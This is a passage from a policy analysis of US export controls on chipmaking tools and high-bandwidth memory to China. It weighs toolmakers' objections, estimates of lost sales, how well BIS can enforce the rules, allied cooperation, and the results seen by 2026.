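American toolmakers opposed the stricter drafts. Hawkins reports that they warned of catastrophic harm to their business and spent months arguing against unilateral restrictions on important Chinese customers, including the six Huawei suppliers. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents the US chip industry, later made the same argument about the Affiliates Rule. Its first request was that BIS avoid unilateral controls that put American companies at a disadvantage.

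Business groups also objected to how the government made the rules. In a letter published by the National Foreign Trade Council, they said officials were about to tighten the December package again while it was still open for comment. They said officials had not properly consulted industry and could give away market share to foreign competitors. BIS still issued its corrections in January 2025.

The chip industry had complained about the complexity of the controls before the December package. A year earlier, according to Export Compliance Daily (2023), a Semiconductor Industry Association official named Thornton said that companies were still struggling to understand the 2022 and 2023 rules. She wanted rules that companies could follow without having to interpret "the spirit of the law". The two December rules added more than 200 pages. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes constant updates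 whose explanations are often buried in technical detail.

The package's harshest critics also object to its complexity but want a different remedy. Allen argued for simple controls that BIS updates quickly and often, while Schneider complained that the existing ones would mainly enrich lawyers. A country-wide ban on a type of machine would give both the clarity they want, because the seller would not need to know what the factory makes. But toolmakers would lose many of the sales that the existing rules allow.

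Estimates of those lost sales vary with the interests of whoever makes them. Senator Alex Padilla and Representative Zoe Lofgren, both from California, wrote to the Commerce Department in 2024 that some companies risked a "death spiral". Patel and colleagues answered with the companies' own results. The chief executive of Applied Materials had estimated that trade rules shut the company out of more than 10% of the Chinese market in 2023, yet it grew faster than the overall market for wafer-making equipment. Its finance chief had said the company would ship machines elsewhere if they could not go to China.

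The House committee's later data allow a rough estimate of the direct loss. The fall in the three large American toolmakers' sales to restricted Chinese companies between 2022 and 2024 comes to about $1 billion a year, or close to 5% of what the three earned from China in fiscal 2025. But this estimate covers the effects of all the controls since 2022, and some of the lost business probably moved to Chinese customers that were not yet restricted.

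Another objection is that export controls backfire by creating Chinese competitors. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, warned in 2023 that they could spur an industry led by rivals. Rhodium Group judged that US controls had so far accelerated China's drive for self-reliance, and for that reason called the package a big bet. Patel and colleagues, like Allen, replied that Beijing would replace foreign tools with or without controls.

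### Whether BIS could enforce the rules

BIS expected the package to generate a manageable amount of paperwork, roughly 590 applications, notices and reports a year. Verifying the information in them is much harder, because American officials cannot freely inspect Chinese factories.

The agency's budget is small for that task. It is about $190 million before the requested 60% increase, according to AI Frontiers' figures. The penalty BIS imposed on Applied Materials in 2026 was larger.

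CSIS doubted that penalties were high enough to deter violations. The largest administrative fine in BIS's history was then $300 million, while the Chinese market for AI chips was worth tens of billions of dollars a year. The Applied Materials case suggests that detection matters more than the maximum fine. BIS fined the company twice the value of the equipment. At that rate, a seller with a 30% profit margin would lose money on average if BIS caught more than 15% of its illegal sales (0.30 ÷ 2). But BIS took until 2026 to penalise shipments from 2020 to 2022, and SMIC had the equipment in the meantime.

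Allen and Schneider also questioned how BIS learns about violations. It took a private company's teardown of a Huawei chip to reveal that TSMC had made it. Allen contrasted this with the 1970s and 1980s, when the CIA did extensive work to support export controls. He thought BIS presumed a factory innocent until it found proof, as the police would. He wanted it to act on suspicion instead, as agencies do when they withdraw an official's security clearance.

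His complaint that the government could manage only one update a year proved too pessimistic. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, counted four far-reaching updates in the last months of the Biden administration, including the two December rules. BIS corrected its DRAM limits within weeks. Reaching agreement among departments, companies and allies seems to have been the slow part, and more staff at BIS would not necessarily speed it up.

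### Where the two sides disagree on the facts

Officials believed that waiting would persuade allies to adopt similar controls. Hawkins reported in late November 2024 that Japan and the Netherlands had shown little interest in matching the planned rules before Donald Trump returned to office. The controls the two countries added in January 2025 were modest. The delay seems to have won little allied cooperation on tools, and it was not needed for HBM. But the officials were right that allies would resent being forced, as the Dutch reaction to the MATCH Act has shown. It is still unknown whether ASML and Tokyo Electron would obey an American order that their governments opposed.

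The defence of calibration also depends on sellers being able to tell ordinary factories from advanced ones. Most of the public evidence suggests that they can't. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and YMTC had obtained American equipment through shell companies and partners, and BIS would have had less need for eight new red flags if its earlier rules on use had worked well. Patel believes that toolmakers usually know how their machines are used, because they service them and receive data from them. If he is right, larger penalties could make the existing rules work better, but if sellers really are deceived, only broader bans would help. BIS does not appear to have published figures that would show which is true.

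Despite its gaps, the HBM control has held up better than its critics feared. About half of the AI chips Huawei planned for 2026 probably have no HBM, even after the stockpiling. The critics' warning about CXMT looks more accurate. By 2026 the company had made HBM3E samples with largely foreign equipment, although its yields were still poor. Its progress over the next year or two will depend partly on machines that BIS and allied governments allowed it to buy.

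The catastrophe that the toolmakers predicted has not happened. China's share of their revenue has fallen since 2024, but the AI boom has brought them orders from elsewhere. Their good results under the existing rules are weaker evidence of how they would do under stricter ones, because Patel and colleagues themselves attribute much of the earlier growth to Chinese buyers who exploited gaps in the rules and expected the United States to close them. Closing all the gaps at once would cost the companies more, and how much more would depend largely on whether their Japanese and Dutch competitors had to follow the same rules.
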